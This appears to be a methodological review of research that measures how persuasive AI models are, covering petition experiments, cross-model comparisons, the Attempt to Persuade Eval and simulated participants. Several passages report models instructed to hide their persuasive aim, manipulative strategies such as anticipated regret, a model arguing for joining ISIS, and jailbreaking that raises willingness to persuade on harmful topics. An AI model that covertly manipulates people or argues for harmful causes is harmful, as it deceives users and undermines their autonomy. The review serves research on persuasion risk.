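Psychologists have measured the part of this gap between intention and behaviour. Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) combined 47 experiments that strengthened people's intention to do something. Intentions rose by 0.66 SD, but behaviour changed by only 0.36 SD. For exercise, *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* puts the gap at 48% and attributes it to people who intended to exercise but didn't.

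An opinion about an issue is further from action than an intention is. *Scientific Impact on Socially Beneficial Behaviors*, a review of attempts to change behaviour, found that those aimed at knowledge, beliefs or general attitudes were among the least effective. Improving people's habits, social support or access to what they needed worked best.

The table lists the usual outcomes in rough order of what they cost the participant.

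| Outcome | What it costs the person | Main weakness as a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention to act | Nothing | Many people don't follow through |
| Click | A moment's effort | Curiosity can look like support |
| Petition signed with a real name | Some privacy, and perhaps unwanted emails | Signing is easy when the form is already on the screen |
| Money given | Money the person could have kept | The sums are usually small and come from the researchers |

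The order can change with the details of the task. A hundred clicks may be more trouble than one signature, and redirecting money that researchers have already set aside for charity costs the participant nothing. A decision about money can also reflect something other than persuasion, as when participants in the Google DeepMind finance studies staked a bonus on their own final choice.

Another drawback of asking about intentions is that the question can change what people do. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, found that this happens because people don't see the question as an attempt to influence them. The effect weakened when the researchers taught people to see it that way. A study that asks people how likely they are to sign a petition before offering it to them may therefore raise signing in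 every group.

### The two petition experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues used real petitions from British organisations, including the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, Liberty and the Woodland Trust. In each experiment, they randomly assigned participants to one of eight petitions and to either a persuasive conversation or a neutral one. Conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. Afterwards, participants who said they wanted to sign could go on to the form, and the researchers counted a signature only if the participant completed it.

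The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants and used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A persuasive model received a fixed prompt to give information about the issue, a fixed prompt to give information about the organisation, or a prompt drawn at random from the pool of 200. The second experiment, in March 2026, had 9,950 participants and used GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It kept six of the petitions, replaced two, and compared eight strategies for getting people to act.

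The two experiments produced 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, so roughly 3,200 people seem to have taken part in both. The second experiment is a good but not fully independent repeat of the first.

| Action | First experiment, compared with a neutral chat | Second experiment, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Directed charity money to the petition's sponsor | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
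| Share of own bonus donated to the sponsor | +4.9 pp | Not measured |
| Clicks to raise money for the sponsor, out of 100 | +2.3 | Not measured |

In the first experiment, participants could switch the charity money they had raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator, and in the second they chose where to send 25 pence. None of this money was their own. The donations came from bonuses of 50 pence to £4 and rose by about 8 pence on average. The result for clicks is the weakest, because it lost statistical significance when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

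*AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI conversation nearly doubled the signing rate, from about 21% to about 40%, which matches the second experiment's effect. About a fifth of people signed after chatting about something like recycling or fluoride, so signing was clearly easy in this setting. A campaign that emailed strangers a link would probably start from a much lower rate.

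Better strategies were only part of the reason the effect was larger in the second experiment. Both experiments included the prompt to give information about the issue, and its effect on signing rose from about 12 to 16 points. The newer models or the different petitions may account for that increase.

### Eight strategies for getting a signature

Hackenburg and colleagues took the strategies in the second experiment from research on persuasion and political campaigns.

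| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Added signatures (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Stir empathy and moral outrage with vivid descriptions | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
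| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Impact information | Show what one person's action can achieve | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Issue information | Give facts and expert findings about the cause | 16.2 |

Every strategy worked, and the differences between them were modest but larger than chance alone would easily produce (p = 0.002). O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) similarly concluded, about persuasive messages generally, that *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) found that an AI writing tool on the petition site Change.org changed the text of petitions but not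 how they fared.

### Effects on opinions did not predict effects on signing

To compare opinions with actions, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated how much each experimental condition affected support for the petition and how much it affected signing. Across the 15 persuasive conditions in the first experiment (five models, each with three types of prompt), the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed detectably from zero.

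Giving information is the clearest example of a strategy that changed opinions more than others did without getting more people to act. In the first experiment, prompting the model to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition almost three times as much as the random prompts did, but it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the random prompts. In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Conditions in which people said they had learned more had larger effects on support (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but not on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

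These correlations compare conditions rather than individual people, so someone who comes to support a petition may still be more likely to sign it. Opinion ratings may also still be useful for detecting persuasion, since on average the persuasive conversations raised both support and signing.

The ratings were a poor guide to which conversation would produce the most signatures. A campaign that chose the issue-information strategy for its effect on opinions would have gained about two-thirds as many extra signatures as one that used the combined strategy. Some strategies had no detectable effect on support for the petition, yet each raised signing by more than 16 points. Researchers who measured only opinions could have dismissed these strategies as harmless.

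### How much the missing correlation shows

The first experiment has only fifteen points for estimating the correlation, and the second has only eight. The standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The results make a nearly perfect relationship unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate one, and the second experiment alone doesn't rule out a strong one.

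Random error in the effects also hides correlations. The correlation researchers can expect to observe is roughly:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(real share of variation in opinion effects × real share of variation in signing effects)

For the second experiment, the published test of differences between strategies gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in signing was real. Its chi-squared statistic was 22.4, and chance alone would produce about 7 on average, so about 7/22.4, or 31%, of the variation between strategies was probably noise. If the opinion effects contained no noise, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.6 × √0.69, or about 0.5. Noise alone doesn't explain a result of 0.18 well, so the small number of strategies is the more serious problem.

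Noise matters more in the first experiment, where each condition had only about 430 people. The standard error of each estimated effect on signing was about 2 percentage points. If the true effects had a similar standard deviation, half of the observed variance would be noise, and a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.42, which is well within the confidence interval.

The narrow range of signing effects makes this worse, because when strategies are almost equally good at getting signatures, even an excellent predictor has little variation to explain. Effects on petition support varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 SD, and they correlated strongly with learning, so they can't have been mostly noise.

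Hackenburg and colleagues checked their main results by adjusting for demographics, leaving out one petition at a time and using other statistical models. They also preregistered the correlation for the second experiment. These checks make it less likely that a single petition or a convenient choice of analysis produced the findings, but they can't make up for having so few conditions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, researchers would need about 29 conditions even if they measured every effect perfectly. With 1,000 people per condition, they would need 29,000 participants plus a control group.

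The result for information is stronger evidence than the correlations because it compares large groups of people. In the second experiment, about 1,000 people talked with a model using the issue-information strategy and 7,000 with a model using one of the other strategies, whose effects on signing averaged about 20 points. The observed gap was 4 points, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 between groups of that size. However, the other strategies were written specifically to get people to act. Information did about as well as the more general random prompts in the first experiment.

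Earlier research gives a reason for caution about the broader claim. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared 22 kinds of variation in messages across 317 studies and found their relative effectiveness "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this review among research showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour don't always correspond, which is odd because the review stresses how similar they are. In their later contests between AI and human persuaders, AI also outperformed canvassers on both opinions and donations.

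What participants were asked to rate may explain part of the disagreement. In the petition experiments, they rated the petition and its sponsor, not the act of signing. The review of behaviour-change programmes found that targeting attitudes towards a behaviour worked better than targeting general attitudes. Answers to a question such as "Would it be worth your while to sign this?" might therefore have predicted signatures better than answers to a question about the cause.

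Ten petitions and 23 conditions are enough to show that researchers shouldn't assume the best way to change opinions is also the best way to get people to act, but they are too few to establish that opinions and actions are unrelated.

### Persuasion and mobilisation

Political scientists distinguish persuading people who disagree from mobilising people who already agree. Hackenburg and colleagues found signs of both when they split participants by their starting views. The effect on opinions was mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the effect on actions was mostly among those who did. In the first experiment, supporters were people who started above 5 on the seven-point scale.

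This could explain how one strategy can change opinions more while another gets more signatures. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, half are supporters. A model that gives facts might raise support among the 50 non-supporters by one point, and get 4 of them and 8 supporters to sign. A model that helps people make a plan might raise support among the non-supporters by 0.2 points, and get 2 of them and 18 supporters to sign. The facts would raise average support across all 100 people five times as much (0.5 points against 0.1), but the planning would produce 20 signatures instead of 12.

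Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a ceiling effect explained the pattern and concluded that it didn't. A ceiling on the rating scale also couldn't explain why conversations had more effect on signing among supporters. But the analysis was exploratory, so the pattern still needs a planned test with enough people on each side.

If the pattern holds, the choice of participants can hide much of a model's influence on behaviour. The conspiracy experiments, for example, excluded firm believers. A model might have led these people to protest or harass someone without changing their minds.

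### Recording a hidden aim

The persuasive models in both petition experiments were instructed to hide their aim, so a study that measures actions can involve concealment even if its title mentions only persuasion.

A hidden aim doesn't by itself make a conversation manipulative. Apart from its hidden aim, the issue-information strategy comes close to rational persuasion. Other strategies are harder to classify. Anticipated regret resembles the appeals to guilt that Akbulut and colleagues counted as manipulative cues, and commitment escalation relies on people's wish to be consistent with what they have just said. The total of +19.7 points covers all of these strategies together.

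Concealment may also have increased the effect. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, people who saw a question as an attempt to influence them adjusted their behaviour to compensate if they had enough attention to spare. But a model can hardly lead someone towards a pledge to sign a petition without revealing its aim, so participants may have noticed the aim even though the researchers had instructed the model to hide it.

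Reports should ideally list the action and the concealment separately. For the second petition experiment, the action could be listed as "signed a real petition with name and email address, +19.7 pp compared with a neutral chat", and the concealment as "model instructed to hide its persuasive aim". The report should break the effect down by strategy, so that readers can distinguish the effect of using facts from that of using regret or social commitment. It should also state what participants knew beforehand, how many guessed the aim, and whether they could withdraw their signatures after learning of it. To measure how much the concealment contributed, researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the participants at the start that the model wants them to sign.

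## Comparing scores across models and tasks

Persuasion scores for different models usually come from different experiments, so a higher score may reflect a better persuader or an easier test. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by randomly assigning people from one population to several models.

### Several models and one group of participants

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared how persuasive frontier models are on political issues in two experiments, with 12,988 people in August 2025 and 6,157 in November. The models argued about whether to raise the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Most of the control group watched an unrelated video.

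In November, each model argued against the view the participant already held. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took its side, compared with the control group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | For lower fees | Against lower fees | For a higher wage | Against a higher wage | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4 (26.9–35.9) | 7.1 (2.5–11.7) | 20.1 (12.5–27.7) | 16.2 (13.2–19.2) | 18.7 (8.7–28.6) |
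| GPT-5 | 22.5 (18.0–27.0) | 9.1 (4.6–13.6) | 17.5 (10.1–24.9) | 14.0 (11.0–17.0) | 15.6 (9.9–21.3) |
| Gemini 3 | 25.2 (20.8–29.6) | 5.2 (0.5–9.8) | 15.2 (7.6–22.8) | 13.4 (10.4–16.3) | 14.7 (6.5–23.0) |
| Grok 4 | 19.1 (14.8–23.5) | 4.9 (0.3–9.5) | 13.3 (6.3–20.4) | 10.2 (7.2–13.3) | 11.8 (5.9–17.8) |

The combined intervals are wide and overlap heavily, mainly because some tasks were much easier than others for every model. Comparing the models within each task removes that variation and reveals a difference between models that the overlap hides. Claude beat Grok by 12.3, 2.2, 6.8 and 6.0 points, an average of 6.8, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 10. Its average lead over GPT-5 was 2.9 points, with an interval of roughly −1 to 7. On these four tasks Claude was clearly more persuasive than Grok, but the experiment can't establish whether it was more persuasive than GPT-5.

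In August, the models argued for lower fees and against a higher wage, whatever the participant's own view.

| Model | For lower fees | Against a higher wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 (19.8–25.1) | 15.9 (13.6–18.2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 (18.4–23.3) | 14.1 (11.8–16.4) |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 (16.4–21.6) | 11.7 (9.5–13.9) |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 (16.2–21.4) | 12.7 (10.6–14.8) |

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a Claude model, Opus 4.6, was consistently the best of their models in the contests with human persuaders.

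The e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between any two of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b in how often people chose sponsored books. But each model had only about 80 shoppers under each set of instructions. By the formula given earlier, the experiments could reliably detect only differences of at least about 22 percentage points with groups of that size. The models may have been equally good at selling books, or the experiments may have missed quite large differences.

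### Controls and units

Suppose one team finds that model A raises agreement by 10 points more than a neutral chat, and another finds that model B raises it by 7 points more than a one-sided leaflet. If the leaflet raises agreement by 5 points more than a neutral chat, B's effect compared with a neutral chat is about 12 points, so B is more persuasive than A even though its reported effect is smaller.

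Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a campaign video in favour of lower fees. The chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. This comparison is useful to a campaign choosing between the two, but the video lasted 43 seconds while a chat could last more than eight minutes, so the gap reflects the format and the time spent as well as the quality of the persuasion.

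The same data can produce different rankings depending on the units used. In one study, 10% of the control group and 20% of the persuaded group sign a petition. In another, the shares are 40% and 55%. The second study has the larger effect in percentage points (15 versus 10), but the first has the larger increase relative to its control group (100% versus 37.5%).

| | Control group | Persuaded group | Odds ratio | Gain |
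|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 10% | 20% | (20/80) ÷ (10/90) = 2.25 | 10 pp |
| Second study | 40% | 55% | (55/45) ÷ (40/60) = 1.83 | 15 pp |

The first study has the larger odds ratio, but the second has the larger gain. The gain matters more to a campaign that wants signatures, because the second conversation produced 15 extra signatures per 100 people and the first produced only 10. Neither measure solves the problem that the two studies began with very different control groups.

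The ranking of real models can also depend on the unit. In August, GPT-4.1 moved people further than Grok 4 on the five-point scale for the minimum wage (0.52 points against 0.46), but Grok 4 moved more people into opposing the increase (12.7 percentage points against 11.7). The scale records a change from strong to mild support, while the percentage counts only people who end up opposing the increase. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the two models could be equally persuasive even though each scores higher on one measure.

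Reporting shifts in standard deviations has a similar problem. A shift of 5 points is 0.20 SD if the standard deviation of people's answers is 25, and 0.33 SD if it is 15. A model tested on people with similar views will therefore look more persuasive in SD units, even if it moves them no further.

### Issues, participants and conversation length

In November, Grok was the least persuasive model on the fees task, yet it raised support for lower fees by 19.1 points. That was more than Claude, the most persuasive model on the wage task, raised opposition to a higher wage (16.2 points). If one team had tested only Grok on fees and another only Claude on wages, a reader comparing their results would have wrongly ranked Grok above Claude.

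Differences between participants can affect scores about as much as differences between models. A technical fault stopped Chen and colleagues from showing a campaign video about the minimum wage, so they borrowed an estimate from an earlier experiment in which a video had moved opinion by 9.7 percentage points. When they reweighted the earlier participants to resemble their own, the estimate fell to 5.9 points. This 3.8-point drop is almost as large as the 4.2-point gap between the best and worst models on the same issue. Comparing results from different countries can be even riskier, since Akbulut and colleagues found differences between India, the UK and the US.

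Scores expressed as percentiles of human performance are also hard to compare. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o's arguments, both based on the Reddit forum r/changemyview. When OpenAI had contractors rate the arguments, the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. In the University of Zurich's covert experiment on the forum itself, it reached about the 98th. This gap doesn't show that the model had become more persuasive, because the two tests used different judges and human writers, and the Zurich comments included invented personal histories.

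Longer conversations leave more room for argument. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that limiting their models to human message lengths and typing speeds reduced the persuasive effect by 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5), about the size of their models' lead over elite debaters. Models can also write different amounts within the same time limit. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, GPT-5 wrote a median of 1,096 words per conversation, compared with 769 for Claude, 579 for Grok and 562 for Gemini.

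Whether to equalise length depends on the research question. A campaign could use everything a fast, wordy model writes, so forcing it to be brief would hide a real advantage. But a researcher who wants to know which model chooses better arguments needs a second test with a word limit.

### Prompts

Giving every model the same instructions may not be a fair comparison, because one prompt can suit some models better than others. Chen and colleagues randomly gave each model either a plain instruction to persuade or the information prompt that had worked best in the 2025 political experiments. The table shows the combined effects from November, in percentage points.

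| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranked first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt. Its drop probably isn't due to chance, because GPT-4.1 had a smaller drop in August, from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

To look for a reason, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 was unusually likely to suggest concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, and conversations with more of these suggestions had larger changes in opinion. Explicit sources and numbers had almost no association with persuasion. This seems to conflict with the evidence on claim density, although counting claims differs from rating how prominent the evidence is. Both findings are correlations.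 A model might suggest calling a representative only after the participant has started to agree, in which case the suggestion would result from persuasion rather than cause it.

Prompt wording also made a big difference to how many people chose sponsored books. When Salvi and colleagues told the models to promote these books, 61.2% of people chose one, but the share fell to 40.7% when the researchers also told the models to hide the persuasion.

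Comparisons are fairer when researchers give each model the same set of prompts and report both the average and the best result. They should choose each model's best prompt using one group of participants and measure its effect on another group. Otherwise the best prompt's score will be too high, because it probably scored best partly by luck.

### Refusals and the Attempt to Persuade Eval

Refusals can also change which model ranks first. Suppose model A moves people by 12 points when it argues, but refuses in half of its conversations and has no effect in those, so its average effect is 6 points. Model B always argues and moves people by 8 points. B is more persuasive as released, although A is more persuasive when it argues.

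Refusals can't explain the rankings in Chen and colleagues' experiments, because the models complied in every conversation but one. Refusals matter much more on more harmful topics, as GPT-5.2's behaviour in the conspiracy experiments showed.

The Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) measures a model's willingness to persuade separately from its success. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) defines an attempt as any content that appears aimed at shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it works. The test has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone considers harmful.

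For each topic, the model under test is told to persuade a user, played by a second model, whose belief starts between 0 and 20 out of 100. An evaluator model reads the conversation and classifies whether the latest message tries to persuade. A separate check looks for refusals, so a response can be an attempt, a refusal, or neither. In the published examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining the terrorist group ISIS, while a small Llama model refused to argue for a scheme to exploit children. Given another such scheme, Qwen3-32b talked about how the police catch offenders instead of arguing for it.

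Kowal and colleagues found that many open and closed models often tried to persuade people on harmful topics, and that jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) could make them more likely to try. The harmless categories help to interpret these results, because a model that argues readily for a harmless opinion but not for a crime evidently understands the task and is refusing.

APE tests whether a model obeys a direct request to persuade. Kowal and colleagues point out that a model persuading people covertly to pursue its own goal would be a different case. To find out how persuasive a model that refuses some requests could be, researchers can measure its effect on people using topics it accepts, or test a version without safeguards. They shouldn't just drop the refusals and compare the remaining conversations, because two models may refuse different topics or different people,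 and the groups would no longer be randomly assigned.

### Model versions

A score goes out of date when the developer replaces the model, and the new model may keep the old name. The 2025 political experiments, for example, included two versions of GPT-4o. Linch notes that until June 2026 the published studies had tested only models from 2024 and 2025.

Researchers can link old results to new ones by testing one unchanged model in both experiments. Grok 4 appeared in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments. When the models argued for lower fees, Claude Sonnet 4 beat Grok by 3.6 percentage points in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat it by 12.3 in November. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 was better than Sonnet 4 at this task. The comparison is imperfect because the November experiment included only people who had disagreed at first, and their views could shift further. When the models argued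 against a higher wage, Claude's lead over Grok grew much less, from 3.2 points to 6.0.

### The 2025 meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines results from several studies into one estimate, so all of these obstacles apply to it too. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, looked for experiments up to May 2025 that compared models with human persuaders. They screened 112 papers and preprints, and seven met their criteria. These contained 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants, almost half of them from a single paper.

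The researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The pooled effect was 0.02 in the models' favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), so on average there was no detectable difference between models and people.

The individual results varied a lot around that average. The I² statistic, which estimates the share of this variation due to real differences between studies rather than chance, was 76%. That is unsurprising, because the outcomes ranged from quiz answers to people's opinions of how convincing a message was.

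Hölbling and colleagues then tested whether the model, the conversation format or the topic explained the variation. None of them had a detectable effect when analysed alone. In a combined analysis, all three did, and together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies:

| Comparison | Difference in g, analysed alone | Difference in g, combined analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Single message instead of a conversation | −0.05 | −0.49 |
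| Claude 3 models instead of GPT-4 models | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| GPT-3 models instead of GPT-4 models | −0.06 | +0.22 |
| Politics instead of health | −0.04 | −0.22 |

The researchers warn that the combined analysis may overfit, describing the quirks of a few studies instead of a general pattern. The list of studies supports this concern. Every GPT-3 comparison used a single message, while every Claude comparison used a conversation. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, in two papers, one on political debates and one on health stories. The large apparent advantage of conversation therefore depends heavily on how those two papers differ. It is also hard to believe that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4.

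The newest model in the analysis was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the pooled result summarizes the early experiments reasonably well but is a poor guide to current models, which have since beaten elite debaters and professional canvassers at persuasion.

### A profile instead of a single score

Even with one population and one set of prompts, a single persuasion score would combine measures that produce different rankings. In the petition experiments, the conversations that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 was best at promoting the theories, and Gemini 3 Pro was best at refuting them.

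A profile keeps the measures apart. The figures below are invented, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Outcome and comparison | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapport | Wish to talk again, 0–100, compared with a standard chatbot | +8 (5 to 11) | +2 (−1 to 5) |
| Covert manipulation | People choosing the hidden target, compared with a neutral assistant | +6 pp (1 to 11) | +14 pp (9 to 19) |
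| Falsehood construction | Belief in false claims, 0–100, compared with a neutral chat | +4 (1 to 7); refused 60% of the time | +12 (9 to 15); refused 2% of the time |
| Rational persuasion | Agreement, 0–100, compared with a neutral chat | +13 (11 to 15) | +9 (7 to 11) |

B scores higher than A (9.25 to 7.75) in a simple average of the four numbers, but A scores higher (about 8.7 to 8.0) if rapport and rational persuasion count twice. The data don't determine which weights are right, and it isn't clear what it means to add a point on wanting to talk again to a percentage point of people steered into a bad purchase. The four separate scores are more useful to someone with a particular decision to make. A company choosing a customer-service model would worry about B's hidden steering, while a regulator might ask what A could do without its refusals.

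### Noise in rankings

In a ranking of many models, the top score probably reflects some luck as well as ability. Models tested on few people are especially likely to rank at the top or bottom, because their scores vary most by chance.

Partial pooling reduces this problem by moving each score towards the group average, and moving the least certain scores furthest:

adjusted score = average + w × (model's score − average)

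w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the models' true scores, which researchers estimate from the data, and s is the standard error of the model's measured score. Suppose the average effect is 13 points and τ is 1.5. A new model scores 18 in a small test with a standard error of 3, and an established one scores 16 in a large test with a standard error of 1. For the new model, w is 2.25/11.25, or 0.2, and its adjusted score is 14.0. For the established model, w is 2.25/3.25, or about 0.7, and its adjusted score is 15.1. The adjustment puts the established model ahead, though more data could reverse the order again.

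Hackenburg and colleagues used this method for their human persuaders, and the adjustment was large. Each elite debater had only about 18 conversations. If answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error for one debater is about 3.5 points, while the researchers estimated the true spread between people of the same type at about 0.7 points. A debater who seemed to be 8 points better than the others would then get an adjusted lead of about 0.3 points.

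However, the method also lowers the score of a model that really is exceptional. It needs a reasonable number of models to estimate τ well, so it helps little when there are only two. In that case, the confidence interval for the difference between them is more useful.

### Simulated participants and model judges

Human trials are slow and expensive, so many developers have one model try to persuade another. In OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay tests, for example, one model tries to get another to donate money or say a particular word. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) used simulated sceptics because its design needed more than 135,000 trials per model and exposed the listener to propaganda. It also argues that models are valid stand-ins because they learned from human writing, but researchers need to test that assumption.

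Success rates depend heavily on the simulated listener. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) reports that the same persuader, using the same method, succeeded 37% of the time on a new benchmark and between 89% and 100% on three others. Each benchmark had its own rules, so the rates are hard to interpret on their own. On the new benchmark, three persuasion methods ranked in the same order whichever of three models played the listener and judge. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the simulations were consistent with each other.

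*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compares simulations with data from people who reported their belief after each message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their belief. The rest changed it a lot early on, then gradually returned partway to their original belief.

The researchers compared three kinds of simulated listener. The first was an ordinary language model, and the second was a language model with a map of related beliefs in its prompt. The third used a Bayesian network, which stores probabilities for the statement under debate and for related beliefs. After each message to this listener, a language model identifies each argument and scores its direction, relevance and style. Fixed rules use those scores to update the probabilities, and the language model then writes a reply consistent with the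 updated probabilities.

All three simulated listeners then faced six persuaders. Five were recent models, and the sixth only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". The repeater ranked second with the ordinary listener, first with the one that had the map, and last with the Bayesian one. A developer who chose or trained models using either of the first two could therefore reward repetition. The listener with the map could also respond very unevenly to arguments for and against the same proposition. Its belief that felons should regain the vote rose from 1% to 93% when GPT-5 argued in favour, but stayed at 99% when GPT-5 argued against.

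The Bayesian listener looks more sensible than the other two, and the comparison is good evidence against them. But nobody tested those six persuaders on people, so the comparison doesn't establish that the Bayesian ranking is correct.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that some models' simulated changes of mind were statistically indistinguishable from human ones, but only when the models started from realistic opinions. The simulations got steadily worse as the starting opinion moved away from a real person's. Researchers may therefore need to survey people before simulating them, which reduces the savings from using simulations.

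Model judges are more reliable for some tasks than others. Kowal and colleagues found high agreement between their evaluator and human annotators on whether a message was an attempt to persuade, but they note that earlier efforts to match human judgements of how persuasive a message is had limited success. This makes sense, because a judge can identify an attempt from the text, but whether the attempt succeeds depends on the reader.

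A judge can rate one simulated listener as much more human-like than another even when it is only slightly better at predicting what people end up believing. In Moore and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 rated the Bayesian listener 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, real people 80, and the other two simulated listeners about 64. The researchers also replayed conversations from matching starting beliefs and compared the simulated listeners' final beliefs with those of real people. On a 0–1 scale, the average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian listener and 0.145 for each of the other two. Predicting one person's final beliefs from those of another person with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.151.

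Several checks can catch a poor simulation of human participants before anyone relies on it. Repetition should persuade a simulated participant less than a real argument does, and the participant shouldn't be far easier to move in one direction than the other unless people are too. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses another inexpensive check, comparing models' reactions to r/changemyview arguments with the changes of mind that forum members reported.

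None of these checks shows that a simulation can rank persuaders. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate simulated participants, includes studies that compared average answers with human data. Simulated participants could pass that kind of test by shifting 10 points in response to each of two models, when people shift 12 points for one and 8 for the other. The average shift would match, but the simulation would not show that the first model is more persuasive.

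The most relevant check is to have the same persuaders talk with both people and simulated listeners, then see whether the two sets of results agree on the persuaders' ranking and the gaps between their scores. Three persuaders aren't enough, because two random rankings of three will match one time in six. If the simulation predicts human results for persuaders its designers didn't use to build it, it can help to screen prompts or choose which models to test on people, but the final ranking should still come from human results.

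### A minimum protocol for comparing two models

1. Choose one main outcome and one unit before collecting data, and preregister them. Record each model's exact version, settings and test dates.
2. Recruit from one population and randomly assign people to the two models over the same days, without naming the models.
3. Use the same issues for both models, argue both sides of each, and include enough issues that no single one decides the result. Two are too few, since Claude's lead over Grok ranged from about 2 to 12 points across just two issues.
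4. Give both models the same set of prompts. If the aim is to compare them at their best, spend the same effort on finding a good prompt for each, and test the chosen prompts on new participants.
5. Set the same limits on time and turns, and record how many words and factual claims each model produces.
6. Keep refusals in the main analysis, report how often each model refused, and measure willingness in a separate test.
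7. Include a group that has a neutral chat. The difference between the two models doesn't depend on it, but the size of each model's effect does.
8. Recruit enough people to detect a difference that would matter, using the formula given earlier.
9. Publish the averages or percentages for every group, the standard deviations, and a confidence interval for the difference between the models. If that interval includes zero, report that the test didn't separate them instead of naming a winner.

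## What a result supports outside the experiment

Even a well-run comparison between two models measures only their effect on people who are already talking to them. Outside the study, a model has to reach people and get them to engage before it can change their minds. The change then has to last until they vote, buy or sign something.

### From a million offers to 140 people

Suppose a campaign offers a conversation with a chatbot to 1,000,000 people. The number it has gained some months later is roughly:

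people offered × share who accept × rise in the share who hold the view × share of the rise that lasts

| Step | Assumption | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching people | The campaign contacts 1,000,000 people | 1,000,000 | Chosen for illustration |
| Getting them to engage | 1% accept | 10,000 | Close to the rate for one real advert |
| Changing them | The share who hold the view rises by 10 percentage points | 1,000 | Within the range found with paid participants |
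| Making it last | 14% of the rise remains | 140 | About what remained of AI's effect on policy opinions after 5 to 10 months |

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. The team included the three researchers who later compared frontier models.

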